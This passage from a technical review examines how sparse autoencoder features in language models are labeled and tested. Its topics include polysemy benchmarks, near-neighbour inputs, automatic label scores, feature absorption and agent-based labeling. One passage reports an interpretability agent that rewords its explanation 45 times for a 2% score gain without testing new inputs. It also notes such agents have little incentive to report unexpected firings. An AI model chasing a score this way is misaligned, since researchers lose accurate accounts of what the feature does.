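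Another correction removed whole directions from the activations. For each of 62 words, they subtracted the average activation on the word's synonyms from the average on the word itself, then found the main directions of these differences. Removing 20 directions reduced W − M in GPT-2 from 0.119 to 0.047, and removing 50 made it negative. But the paper also reports that removing 20 directions raised W by 0.019 and lowered M by 0.054, which would have widened the gap to 0.192. Reversing both signs would give a gap of 0.046, close to the reported 0.047, so the signs may be misprinted, although the paper's explanation matches the changes as printed. This discrepancy leaves it uncertain whether a few directions hold most of the word-form effect.

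### PS-Eval

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tested the SAE as a whole. Its benchmark, PS-Eval, contains 1,112 pairs of sentences from the Word-in-Context dataset. Both sentences in a pair contain the same word, with the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest. For example, the "space" where astronauts walk and the "space" between someone's teeth are labeled as different meanings, while the "space" between teeth and an open "space" in the jungle are labeled as the same meaning, though some people would divide these meanings differently.

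For each pair, PS-Eval compares the top features, meaning those that fire most strongly on the target word. They should match only when the word has the same meaning in both contexts, and accuracy is the share of pairs that fit this rule, counting both same-meaning pairs that match and different-meaning pairs that don't. Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top feature. Precision is the share of pairs with the same top feature that have the same meaning, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

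Minegishi and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small and ranked the types by F1: plain ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, came first, followed by JumpReLU, which also suppresses small positive values, and TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features. However, F1 gives no credit for separating different meanings. An SAE whose top feature never changed would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. The middle column below is approximate and follows from the published F1 and recall, given equal numbers of both kinds of pairs:

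| SAE type | Same meaning, same top feature | Different meaning, different top feature | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 90% | 53% | 0.76 |
| JumpReLU (threshold 0.001, adjusted in training) | 99.5% | about 1% | 0.67 |
| TopK (384 features) | 62% | 73% | 0.66 |

This JumpReLU SAE almost always has the same top feature for a word, whatever the word means. The TopK SAE separates meanings best of the three but has the lowest F1. Averaging the two percentages gives an accuracy of about 72% for ReLU, 67% for TopK and 50%, or chance, for JumpReLU. ReLU also ranks first by F1, but JumpReLU ranks above TopK on that measure. TopK SAEs with fewer features did much worse, at around 53% for 192 features. This ranking may not hold for other SAEs, because these were hardly sparse. On average, 531 features of the ReLU SAE fired at once, for activations with only 768 entries.

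As the SAE grew from 6,144 to 49,152 features, accuracy in layer 4 rose from 60% to 67%, but another doubling brought no further gain. In layer 6, accuracy was still rising slightly at the largest size. Ait Hou and Hwa found little difference between SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 features. This is compatible with PS-Eval, because those sizes are mostly beyond the range where Minegishi and colleagues saw large gains, but it may not hold for very small SAEs.

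Depth also seems to help. From around the sixth layer of GPT-2, words with different meanings more often had different top features. This agrees with the decline in R and with Heap and colleagues' finding that features in later layers of trained models depend less on single tokens. But Minegishi and colleagues caution that an SAE whose features fired at random would separate different meanings almost perfectly, because its top features would nearly always differ. The same caution applies to SAEs trained on the output of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. These SAEs separated different meanings more often than SAEs for other parts, but had a lower F1.

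Publicly available SAEs did not do very well. For one trained on Gemma 2 2B, the top feature was the same in 74% of same-meaning pairs and in 70% of different-meaning pairs. That SAE's accuracy was 52%, barely above chance. An SAE for GPT-2 Small reached 66%.

### How an SAE can separate senses when many features do not

Minegishi and colleagues also compared whole vectors. For pairs with different meanings, the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) was larger between SAE feature vectors than between raw activations. They conclude that SAEs make the meanings easier to distinguish. This is compatible with Ait Hou and Hwa's finding that many features are sense-blind.

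Suppose "bank" activates 20 features in a sentence about lending and 20 in a sentence about a river, each at strength 1, with four features in common. The cosine similarity of the two feature vectors is 4/20, or 0.2, so the vectors are far apart. But the four shared features, a fifth of those active in each sentence, do not separate the senses. If one of them were slightly stronger than the rest, it would be the top feature in both sentences, and PS-Eval would count the pair as a failure even though the other 16 features in each sentence distinguish the two senses.

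The larger distance is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes only from pairs with different meanings. Raw activations often share a large component, which keeps their cosine similarity high. Sparse vectors share few nonzero entries, so they can be far apart even when the meaning is the same. Showing that SAEs separate meanings better would require the distance to grow more for different-meaning pairs than for same-meaning pairs.

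Some individual features do follow word senses closely. For "space" in the astronaut sentence, the top feature raised the scores of output tokens such as "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For "space" in the sense of a gap between teeth, another feature raised "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated", but also "shuttle", so the two senses are not fully separated even in this hand-picked example.

### Changing the script instead of the word

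Experiments with Serbian suggest a smaller role for form. Serbian can be written in the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet, with a direct mapping between them, so one can change the spelling of every word without changing its meaning. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) used 30 sentences and Gemma models of five sizes, and measured overlap as the number of features that fire on both texts divided by the number that fire on either. Average overlap was 0.58 for the same sentence in both alphabets and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Overlap for the same sentence rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

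Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, ran a larger experiment with 300 sentences on Gemma-3-27B. The overlap was 0.73 when only the alphabet changed, 0.63 between an English sentence and its paraphrase, and 0.50 between the same sentence in Serbian and Russian. It was 0.39 between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, which share only their meaning, and 0.13 between unrelated sentences.

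These results don't contradict the finding that a shared word matters more than a shared meaning, because Karne recorded the features on the last token of the sentence. By then the model has processed the whole sentence, so the features may reflect its overall meaning more than any single word. Ait Hou and Hwa recorded activations on the polysemous word itself, where the word's identity has the most influence. Their setup is more relevant to a feature that fires on "bank".

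Karne also found that a feature that represents a meaning may not fire on every way of expressing it. He selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels described the content. These features failed to fire on the Serbian version up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase, and failed more often when the Serbian was in Cyrillic script than in Latin script. So a feature's failure to fire on one synonym or translation is not enough to show that it responds to word form.

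### When a second sense is a second meaning

Suppose the "rivers" feature fires on "bank" in many sentences about lending. Sentences with the word in other senses, and sentences about lending without the word, can show what it responds to:

| Sentences | Word-form feature for "bank" | Feature for rivers and lending | Feature for rivers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bank" as a lender | Fires | Fires | Rarely fires |
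| Lending, without "bank" | Rarely fires | Fires | Rarely fires |
| "Bank" in a third sense, as in "blood bank" | Fires | Rarely fires | Rarely fires |
| Rivers, without "bank" | Rarely fires | Fires | Fires |

The firing counts as a second meaning if the feature also fires on "lender", "mortgage" and "credit" in sentences without "bank". It counts as a response to word form if the feature fires on "bank" in several unrelated senses but not on other words for the same things. Testing only two senses isn't enough, because a feature for both rivers and lending would fire on "bank" in either sense. If the feature fires on most words of any kind, like feature 5132, neither explanation fits, and it makes more sense to test for position or part of speech.

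A feature may also need both the word and the sense, firing on "bank" as a lender but not on "lender" or "blood bank". If it also fires on rivers in general, it has two meanings, but the lending one is limited to the word "bank", so "rivers; 'bank' as a lender" would be a better label than "rivers; lending".

Comparing how often the feature fires in each group is better than relying on an SSI below 0.5, because a feature can fire reliably on both senses but more strongly on one. If a feature fires on eight of ten sentences in a group, the 95% confidence interval for its firing rate is roughly 49% to 94%. If it fires on 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%, which is usually enough to tell a reliable response from an occasional one.

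## Testing the feature on near neighbours of the unexpected token

A near neighbour differs from the unexpected input in only one respect, so if the activation changes, we have a better idea why. Sentences from a corpus differ in many ways besides the word and sense being tested. Suppose the "rivers" feature fires on "bank" in "the loan came from the bank". We can change either "bank" or the rest of the sentence, keeping the other fixed.

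### Four sets of inputs

The test uses four sets:

1. The same token in other contexts, e.g. "the nurse phoned the blood bank" or "the engineer replaced the capacitor bank". Sentences about rivers are no use here, because the feature should fire on those anyway.
2. Words of like meaning in the same sentence, e.g. "the loan came from the lender" or "the loan came from the creditor".
3. Words of like spelling in the same sentence, e.g. "blank" or "bunk".
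4. Random words in the same sentence, e.g. "violin" or "Tuesday".

The explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | "bank" in other contexts | "lender", "creditor" | "blank", "bunk" | "violin", "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending is a second meaning | Rarely fires | Fires | Rarely fires | Rarely fires |
| Word-form feature for "bank" | Fires | Rarely fires | Rarely fires | Rarely fires |
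| False trigger from spelling | Sometimes fires | Rarely fires | Sometimes fires | Rarely fires |
| Interference in this one sentence | Rarely fires | Rarely fires | Rarely fires | Rarely fires |
| The earlier words are the trigger | Rarely fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |

A feature that fires on "lender" and "creditor" may have a second meaning, or it may represent a broader concept such as "stores and flows". We can tell these apart by testing it on sentences about subjects between rivers and lending, such as pipelines and household budgets. The feature should fire on these sentences if it represents the broader concept, but not if it only combines rivers with lending.

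The random words are a control. If the feature also fires on "violin", "bank" did not trigger it. A lending feature in a deep layer could behave like this because the vector there for any word after "loan" may contain information about loans. Repeating the test in a neutral sentence, such as "she wrote to the lender", would help show whether the word itself triggers the feature.

When testing words with similar spellings, it helps to check how the model splits each one, because it reads tokens rather than letters. "Bank" is probably a single token, while "bunk" may be split into "b" and "unk". The words that fire a feature may also resemble each other in an unexpected way. In a SPAR research project on automatic labels, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe a Gemma 2 2B feature that was labeled as detecting "short substrings" but actually fires on tokens that end in "u". If the "rivers" feature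 fires on most words that begin with "b", it is responding reliably to a letter, and the label is wrong. The unexpected token is a false trigger only if the feature fires on a few such words but not on most of them.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, examined a Gemma 2 2B feature labeled as detecting multithreading synchronization, which stops two processes from changing the same data at once. The feature fired on locks in Python, C++ and Java code. It did not fire on "He turned the lock on the door", so it isn't detecting the word "lock" itself, and it did not fire on "Sherlock", so the letters alone are not enough. Another feature was labeled "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but it fired on "can't" and stayed at zero on "won't" and "don't". A third responds to the word "terrestrial" and also fires weakly on "aquatic" when both words appear in a list of habitats. Someone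 who saw only "aquatic" would think the feature had a second meaning, but the firing seems to depend on the neighbouring word.

The research group EleutherAI used a stricter test for word form. It put a token that normally fires a feature among 19 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, then checked whether the feature still fired. In the early layers of GPT-2, a substantial portion of the sampled features still fired. For the "rivers" feature, we would have to scramble sentences with "lender" as well, because "bank" alone may be enough to fire a lending feature, even in a meaningless string.

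### How many inputs to test

Repeating an input adds nothing, because the model computes the same activation every time. Twenty tests of "lender" therefore require twenty different sentences. If the feature fires on none of them, its true firing rate on such sentences could still be about 14%, since a feature with that rate would miss all twenty with probability 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. In general, after n silent sentences the upper limit is

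1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. Twenty silent sentences are enough to rule out a second meaning that fires the feature in most sentences about lenders. They are not enough to show that false triggers are rare there. With 100 silent sentences, the limit falls to about 3%. All of this concerns "lender" alone, so we also need several other words for the same thing.

Adding sentences until the result looks convincing produces too many false findings under ordinary statistics. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* proposes tests that let a researcher stop at any point. It applies them to ablation, but the idea also works for firing rates. Suppose we want to know whether the feature fires on more than 5% of sentences with "lender", and we'd expect about 50% if lending is a second meaning. We start with a score of 1 and multiply it by 10 (0.5/0.05)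 whenever the feature fires and by about 0.53 (0.5/0.95) whenever it doesn't. If the true rate is 5% or less and the sentences are independent, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. Two firings in the first three sentences would give a score of about 53, so we could stop there.

We can learn more from each sentence by recording the encoder's total as well as whether the feature fired. If the total for "lender" is just below the threshold and the total for "violin" is far below it, the feature responds somewhat to "lender" even though it doesn't fire. In an SAE with a fixed number of active features, a feature with a high total can also fail to fire because other features had higher totals.

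### Near misses and automatic scores

Someone who sees the feature fire on "bank" might widen its label from "rivers" to "rivers and finance". An automatic score may or may not expose this mistake, depending on the texts it uses. In 2024, EleutherAI described two such scores, detection and fuzzing, which it uses in its labeling library, Delphi. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that these scores are based on the idea that a label should work as a classifier, separating texts that fire the feature from texts that do not.

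For detection, a language model reads the label and five passages at a time, and judges which of the passages fire the feature. EleutherAI used 50 passages that fire it, five from each decile of activation strength, and 20 random passages that don't. The score is the balanced accuracy,

½ × (share of firing passages accepted + share of silent passages rejected)

In fuzzing, the feature fires in every passage, and markers surround some of the passage's tokens. In 50 passages the marked tokens are the ones the feature fired on, and in 20 they are other tokens chosen at random. The judge decides which passages have the right tokens marked.

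Paulo and colleagues note that a label can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection if it describes the right tokens but ignores their context. A large gap between the two scores may therefore mean that the label misses something about the context. However, EleutherAI's judge failed badly on the wrongly marked passages, even though the marks were on random tokens, so fuzzing scores from that experiment are weak evidence of whether a label is too broad.

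Detection has a similar weakness when the silent passages are random. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose its label is just "the word 'stop'", and "stop" accounts for one token in 10,000. With 20 random silent passages of 32 tokens each, there is a 94% chance that none contains the word. In that case, the judge will accept all the firing passages and reject all the silent ones, for a perfect score of 1. If the silent passages are instead about bus stops and stop signs, the judge will accept them too, and the score will fall to 0.5, no better than chance.

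Silent passages of this second kind are near misses, and embedding search is one way to find them. Delphi's third score treats the label as a search query and ranks passages by how similar their embeddings are to the label's. The score is the probability that a passage that fires the feature ranks above one that doesn't. The highest-ranked silent passages are near misses for that label. EleutherAI also looked for near misses among texts that fire similar features, meaning features whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity. It gave those results less weight because similar features often fire on the same text, and a text that fires both is not a counterexample.

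In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) used similarity to choose sentences on which the feature stays silent. They report that these close negatives were better at showing that labels were wrong and exposed biases in existing labeling methods. They attribute the problem to labels that are too broad and overlook polysemanticity. They propose building labels from components and refining explanations step by step along a branching tree. Both changes improved the quality of the explanations. In the "bank" example, "rivers" and "lending" could be separate components, and we could test each against its own near misses, such as passages about canals and passages about insurance.

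Paulo and Belrose found that sentence embeddings are not very sensitive to the activating token, which limits the use of embedding search here. A search for passages like "the loan came from the bank" will find other passages about loans but may miss "blank" or "blood bank", so someone has to write passages containing those.

Texts written to fit a label can also show that the label is wrong, as they did for the "belt" feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs" that such texts failed to activate. The true trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. Someone who trusted the label would have thought "likes" was a strange exception when it failed to activate the feature, although the feature had never responded to verbs in general.

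### Features that miss texts like their own

A low score can come from a poor label or from an erratic feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using labels. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activate it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activate it. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label to the request lowered this share, probably because some labels were too general.

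They applied this test to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (2%) fired on a fifth or fewer. Parkhamchuk and Payne considerably overstate this result when they cite the study as showing that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity. Still, sensitivity correlated only weakly with interpretability (0.24), so a feature with clean examples may not fire reliably on similar text.

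Some generated passages may have failed to fire the feature because GPT-4.1-mini imitated the examples poorly. To check, Tian and colleagues had people who didn't know where each passage came from compare 102 passages with examples that fire the feature. They rated 79% of the 62 generated passages that had failed to fire it as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the real passages that did fire it. Only one generated passage seemed unrelated. The other two groups were small, with 24 real passages and 16 written for other features, and at least one rater was an author. Even so, poor imitation is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

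Sensitivity also declined as SAEs grew. Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 features averaged 0.92 to 0.94, and those with about a million features averaged 0.85 to 0.87, so the failure rate roughly doubled. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven other types of SAE and confirmed that it wasn't due to differences in how often features fire. The averages leave out rare features and any that often stopped firing when their passages were cut to about 20 tokens. These exclusions removed 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger. We don't know whether the excluded features would have been more or less sensitive.

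A silent neighbour is weaker evidence against a second meaning if the feature often misses sentences with that meaning. Suppose we consider a second meaning and a word-form feature equally likely, and the word-form feature would be silent on 95% of sentences with "lender". If a lending feature fires on 90% of sentences about lenders, one silent sentence lowers the probability of a second meaning from 50% to about 10%. If it fires on only 20%, the probability falls only to 46%. We can't know the rate for lending in advance, but we can measure how often the feature fires on new sentences about rivers. If it misses many of those, we should expect it to miss many about lending too, and we'll need a larger test.

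### When another feature has taken over

One cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, where a more specific feature fires in place of a general one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) provides the clearest evidence. It looks for features that represent the first letter of a word, which is a convenient test because the correct answer is always known.

One feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B fires on most tokens beginning with "S". It did not fire on "short", although the model can spell that word and a linear probe recognised its first letter. Another feature, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the figure for the general feature. But it fired about five times as strongly as the general feature usually does, so it added about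 as much of the "starts with S" direction to the model's activations.

Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model was using this contribution. They removed features one at a time and measured the change in the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect, but removing it without its "starts with S" component had no significant effect. The information about the letter had therefore moved into the "short" feature.

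The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions at right angles, each with strength 1, and every decoder direction has length 1. With a separate feature for each, the activations on "short" add up to 2. A single feature pointing midway between them reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2 (about 1.41), so the penalty falls from 2λ to 1.41λ. Combining the directions doesn't worsen reconstruction here, because "short" always begins with "S", whereas the tennis feature in the earlier example reconstructed articles about tennis alone poorly. In a simulation with four concepts, Chanin and colleagues found that the SAE learned clean features when the concepts occurred independently, but learned the mixture when one concept could occur only with another.

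The same thing could happen with "lender". Suppose the "rivers" feature has lending as a second meaning and fires on "creditor" and "mortgage", but a separate feature for the word "lender" has absorbed that case. The feature's failure to fire on "lender" would then make its firing on "bank" look like a false trigger. Testing many words also helps here, because absorption should leave gaps at particular words, while a feature that responds to the word form "bank" should not fire on nearly all the alternatives.

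We can also look for the feature that has taken over by listing the features that fire on "lender" and multiplying each one's activation by the cosine between its decoder direction and a probe for lending. If one of them contributes about as much as the "rivers" feature does on "creditor", absorption is a plausible explanation. The cosine alone could be misleading, since 0.12 would look unimportant in most similarity checks. We can then ablate the feature to test whether its contribution affects the model's output. Without such evidence, absorption is a weak explanation, because it could account for any case where a feature doesn't fire.

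Related forms of a word may also activate different features without absorption. In the first layer of the same model, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for tokens starting with "l" and tokens starting with "L". A test on "bank" should therefore treat "Bank" as a separate input.

### Agents that choose the next input

Testing neighbours by hand is slow, and the best next input depends on the previous result. For example, we would try "mortgage" next if the feature fires on "lender", and "blood bank" if it doesn't. An interpretability agent is a language model that automates this process. It proposes an explanation, writes a text to test it, and uses the resulting activation to choose the next text.

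In SAGE, GPT-5 starts from the ten passages that most strongly activate a feature and proposes four explanations. For each one, it writes a text that should activate the feature. Depending on how strongly the feature activates, GPT-5 accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or keeps it and tries a different text. If it accepts several explanations that don't overlap, it describes the feature as polysemantic.

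Han and colleagues compared SAGE with the labeling method of Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, using GPT-5 for both. They sampled ten features from each of four layers in three models. (For Qwen3-4B, the features come from a transcoder, a close relative of the SAE.) Generative accuracy measures how reliably texts written from a label activate the feature, and predictive accuracy measures how well the label predicts activations on other texts. The averages over the four layers were:

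| Model | Generative accuracy, Neuronpedia | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, Neuronpedia | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

SAGE's large gains are in generative accuracy, which is close to what it optimises, because it accepts an explanation when texts written from that explanation make the feature fire. A label that is too narrow can easily pass this test. For example, "bridges" would produce many texts that fire a feature for transit infrastructure. An agent could also accept "bridges" and "tunnels" as two explanations and conclude that the feature is polysemantic, when it represents one broad concept. The smaller gains in predictive accuracy are better evidence that the labels describe the features more completely.

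Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent a wider choice of tests. It could write texts that should fire the feature, texts that should not, pairs that differ only in the element under test, and texts meant to disprove its current explanation. (Ma, Liang and colleagues used a language model in a similar way to find counterexamples for "reasoning" features.) In one case, the agent wrote sentences about music videos to test whether the word "video" alone would fire a feature. The feature did not fire, and the agent concluded that it concerned recorded evidence.

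On 27 features of Gemma 2 2B, they compared the agent's labels with Delphi's and with those of human experts, who could test their own inputs and steer the model:

| Source of the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The agent and Delphi each had the best label for 13 features, so the two-point difference between them means little. The human experts scored surprisingly far below both methods, so their results don't show where a ceiling on label scores would be. Parkhamchuk and Payne still take the low scores as weak evidence of a ceiling, meaning that many features are too messy for any short label to score well. But the experts almost matched the other two methods on the embedding score, which doesn't need a language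 model to apply the label to each passage. This suggests that much of the gap comes from the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had trouble with detailed labels.

Delphi labeled one feature "The phrase 'so far'", and the label scored 97.5% on detection. A human expert found that the feature also fires on "thus" in "thus far" and on "to" in "to date", but the label that included these cases scored 59%. An agent optimizing for a high score therefore has little incentive to report an unexpected firing. In another run, the agent tested four theories about a feature, then reworded its explanation 45 times for a gain of 2%, without testing any new inputs.

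Some features would confuse the agents and give misleading results on the four-set test, because their firings share a likely next word. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are of this kind. Paulo and colleagues describe one that fires where words associated with reputation are likely to follow and causes Gemma 2 9B to write them. A feature that fires where "account" is likely to come next might fire on "bank", "email" and "expense", which share neither meaning nor spelling. To recognise it, we would have to choose neighbours by their likely next word, for example by comparing "she opened a bank" with "she sat on the bank".

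## Trying to trigger the feature on purpose

A near-neighbour test starts from an input on which the feature already fires. We can also start from text on which the feature shouldn't fire and add something that might trigger it. For the "rivers" feature, we could insert "bank" and "loan" into passages about chess or gardening and count how often the feature fires.

Ma and colleagues ran a large test of this kind on the "reasoning" features mentioned earlier. When inserted words had no effect on a feature, they asked a language model to write texts that would contain reasoning or activate the feature, but not both.

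### Selecting the candidates

Ma and colleagues compared ordinary text with reasoning traces, in which a language model works through a problem step by step. One set of traces covers 1,000 hard mathematics problems (the s1K-1.1 dataset). The other, General Inquiry, covers about 6,000 questions on subjects such as science, logic puzzles and everyday decisions. The ordinary text came from the Pile, a large mixture of books, papers and web pages. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then calculated Cohen's d, the feature's mean on reasoning text minus its mean on ordinary text, divided by the pooled standard deviation. (Apart from its sign, this is the same measure as Ait Hou and Hwa's Sense Selectivity Index.)

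The candidates were the 100 features with the highest d. The main experiments cover seven layers, three in each of two Gemma 3 models and one in a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason. Each layer is paired with both sets of traces, which makes 14 configurations.

Even the best candidates were modest detectors of reasoning, with an average d between 0.68 and 1.04. For one configuration, Ma and colleagues also ranked features by the probability that a random reasoning text activates them more than a random ordinary text does. The top 100 features averaged 0.667, where chance is 0.5.

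The texts also differ in ways unrelated to reasoning, such as subject and style. Cutting a trace to 64 tokens probably keeps the part where the model restates the problem and announces a plan, and loses the later part, where it checks its work or changes course. This selection would then favor a feature for phrases that open an answer. The two sets of traces also produced very different lists of candidates. A feature for reasoning in general should rank high on both lists, but for the Gemma models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 features appeared on both.

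### Inserting a feature's favourite tokens

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues ranked tokens by the feature's average activation on them in the reasoning traces. They added three of the top ten tokens to 500 ordinary texts, placing them at the beginning, at scattered positions, in place of random words, or in a comma-separated list. In four more methods, they inserted pairs or triples of tokens, some with the context that usually precedes them. They calculated d again between the changed and unchanged texts, and classed each feature by its largest d across the eight methods.

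For each range of d, the last column below gives the probability that a randomly chosen changed text would activate the feature more than a randomly chosen unchanged one if activations were normally distributed.

| Class | d | Significance | Changed text wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | p < 0.01 | 71% or more |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | p < 0.01 | 64–71% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | p < 0.05 | 56–64% |
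| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | | About half |

The headline result, that 45% to 90% of candidates responded, counts all of the first three classes. In the strictest class, the share was 23% to 66%:

| Model and layer | s1K, large response | s1K, any response | General Inquiry, large response | General Inquiry, any response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, 17 | 54% | 79% | 47% | 83% |
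| Gemma-3-12B, 22 | 23% | 45% | 33% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-12B, 27 | 38% | 75% | 29% | 64% |
| Gemma-3-4B, 17 | 58% | 90% | 46% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B, 22 | 63% | 90% | 47% | 78% |
| Gemma-3-4B, 27 | 66% | 89% | 39% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B), 19 | 46% | 77% | 25% | 59% |

The result varies more across other models. Features in two Gemma 2 models were much less sensitive to a few words than Gemma 3 features were. In those two models, 43% to 56% of the candidates responded, but only 1% to 8% had a large response.

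In all seven pairs of configurations, candidates from the mathematics traces spread their activation over more tokens than candidates from General Inquiry. Yet in six of the seven pairs, more of the mathematics candidates responded strongly to inserted tokens, which counting tokens in a corpus would not have predicted. Apparently, a feature can have many triggers, and a few of them can be enough to raise its activation.

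### What the classes can hide

Taking the strongest of eight results makes a positive finding more likely, but chance explains few of the positive findings here. With 500 texts in each condition, d has a standard error of about 0.06, so a feature with no real response would reach 0.2 less than 1% of the time, even with eight attempts. The larger problem is that the class doesn't record which method worked, so a feature that responds to "wait" alone can end up in the same class as one that responds only to a whole phrase. In the one configuration with results broken down by method, putting the tokens at the beginning was the strongest method for about 70% of features.

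Ma and colleagues compared the changed texts with the originals, but did not report inserting three random tokens in the same places. Some of the response could come from starting a text with any words that don't belong there. Inserting random tokens would measure this effect.

A feature can also have a moderate d even if it seldom fires. Suppose a feature activates at 10 whenever it fires, and fires on 10% of the ordinary texts. If the inserted words raise this to 30%, d is about 0.5, although the feature still doesn't fire on 70% of the texts with those words. At 43%, d reaches 0.8 and the feature counts as token-driven.

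Ma and colleagues also report activation strengths for Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, where the fewest features responded. The average over all candidates was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the most effective insertion and 558 on reasoning text. They describe the last two as parity, but features with very high activations dominate these averages. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the insertion closed only about a third of the gap between the medians for ordinary and reasoning text.

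Whether a feature's response to inserted words counts against its label depends on the concept. Inserting "Golden Gate Bridge" into a recipe would presumably fire the bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues describe, but this wouldn't be a false trigger, because the recipe now mentions the bridge. The test works for "reasoning" only because inserting three words doesn't normally turn a passage into reasoning. For a "rivers" label, inserting "bank" into a passage about chess would be an informative test, but inserting "river" would not.

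### Why sparsity favours a stable cue

Ma and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect features for cue words. Suppose nearly every reasoning trace contains a word such as "wait", while the rest of the content varies from trace to trace. They model the activation as

h = a·v + b·g

Here v is the direction of the cue and a is its strength. The varied content, g, has strength b. It is random and spread evenly over N other directions, with an average squared length of 1. All the directions are at right angles to each other, and the SAE has a feature for each, so it could reconstruct h exactly without a sparsity penalty.

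With a penalty of λ for each unit of activation, the best code reduces the strength in every direction by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue has all its strength in one direction and loses λ/2 once. The varied content has a typical strength of only b/√N in each direction, so when N is large, most of it falls below the cut-off. The theorem says that the average squared length that survives is at most

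b² × √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√N / (2b)

For example, let a and b both be 1 and let λ be 0.2, so that the cut-off is 0.1. The cue keeps an activation of 0.9, or 81% of its squared length, for any N. The exact expression behind the bound gives these shares for the varied content:

| Directions the content is spread over | Typical strength in each | Squared length that survives |
|---|---|---|
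| 4 | 0.50 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 15% |
| 900 | 0.03 | 0.04% |

A similar result holds for SAEs that keep only the K largest activations. When K is 50 and there are 10,000 directions, at most 11% of the varied content's squared length remains.

The SAE in this model therefore has a strong feature for "wait" and very little for the reasoning around it. Selecting features by comparing reasoning text with ordinary text would find the "wait" feature, but that feature would also fire on "wait" in text without reasoning. The same argument applies to other subjects. If passages about rivers nearly always contained the word "river" but otherwise varied widely, an SAE might learn the word and lose much of the rest.

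However, the theorem assumes that the cue has one direction and reasoning has many. If a language model had a single direction for "revising a plan", the penalty would preserve it as easily as it preserves "wait". The theorem can't settle whether such directions exist, which is what the experiments are meant to find out. It also describes how a fixed set of directions encodes an activation, while a real SAE learns its directions and may have thousands more of them than the activation has dimensions. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their tests, and it can't support much more than that.

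### Counterexamples written by a language model

Across the 14 configurations, 364 candidates did not respond to inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 from each configuration, 248 in total, and asked Gemini 3 Pro to find out what they detect. Gemini received the feature's top tokens and some reasoning traces that strongly activate it, with the activation of each token, and proposed a hypothesis. It then wrote two kinds of text:

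- Texts without reasoning that fit the hypothesis. One of these counts as a false positive if it activates the feature at more than half of its highest level on the reasoning samples.
- Paraphrases of the reasoning traces that keep their meaning but change their wording. One of these counts as a false negative if the activation stays below a twentieth of that highest level.

Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had three valid examples of each. It then used all the results to classify the feature as a genuine reasoning feature or a confound. It classified none of the 248 features as genuine and labeled 236 as confounds with high confidence. The extra experiments with other models and other ways of ranking candidates added 126 features, with the same result.

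Ma and colleagues publish all the examples for one configuration, and some are convincing. One feature fires on "I" in the phrase "First, I need to". It fires about equally strongly whether the sentence is about counting marbles or is "First, I need to wipe the table." When the marble problem begins "Start by noting the 7 marbles" instead, the feature doesn't fire, so it almost certainly detects a phrase.

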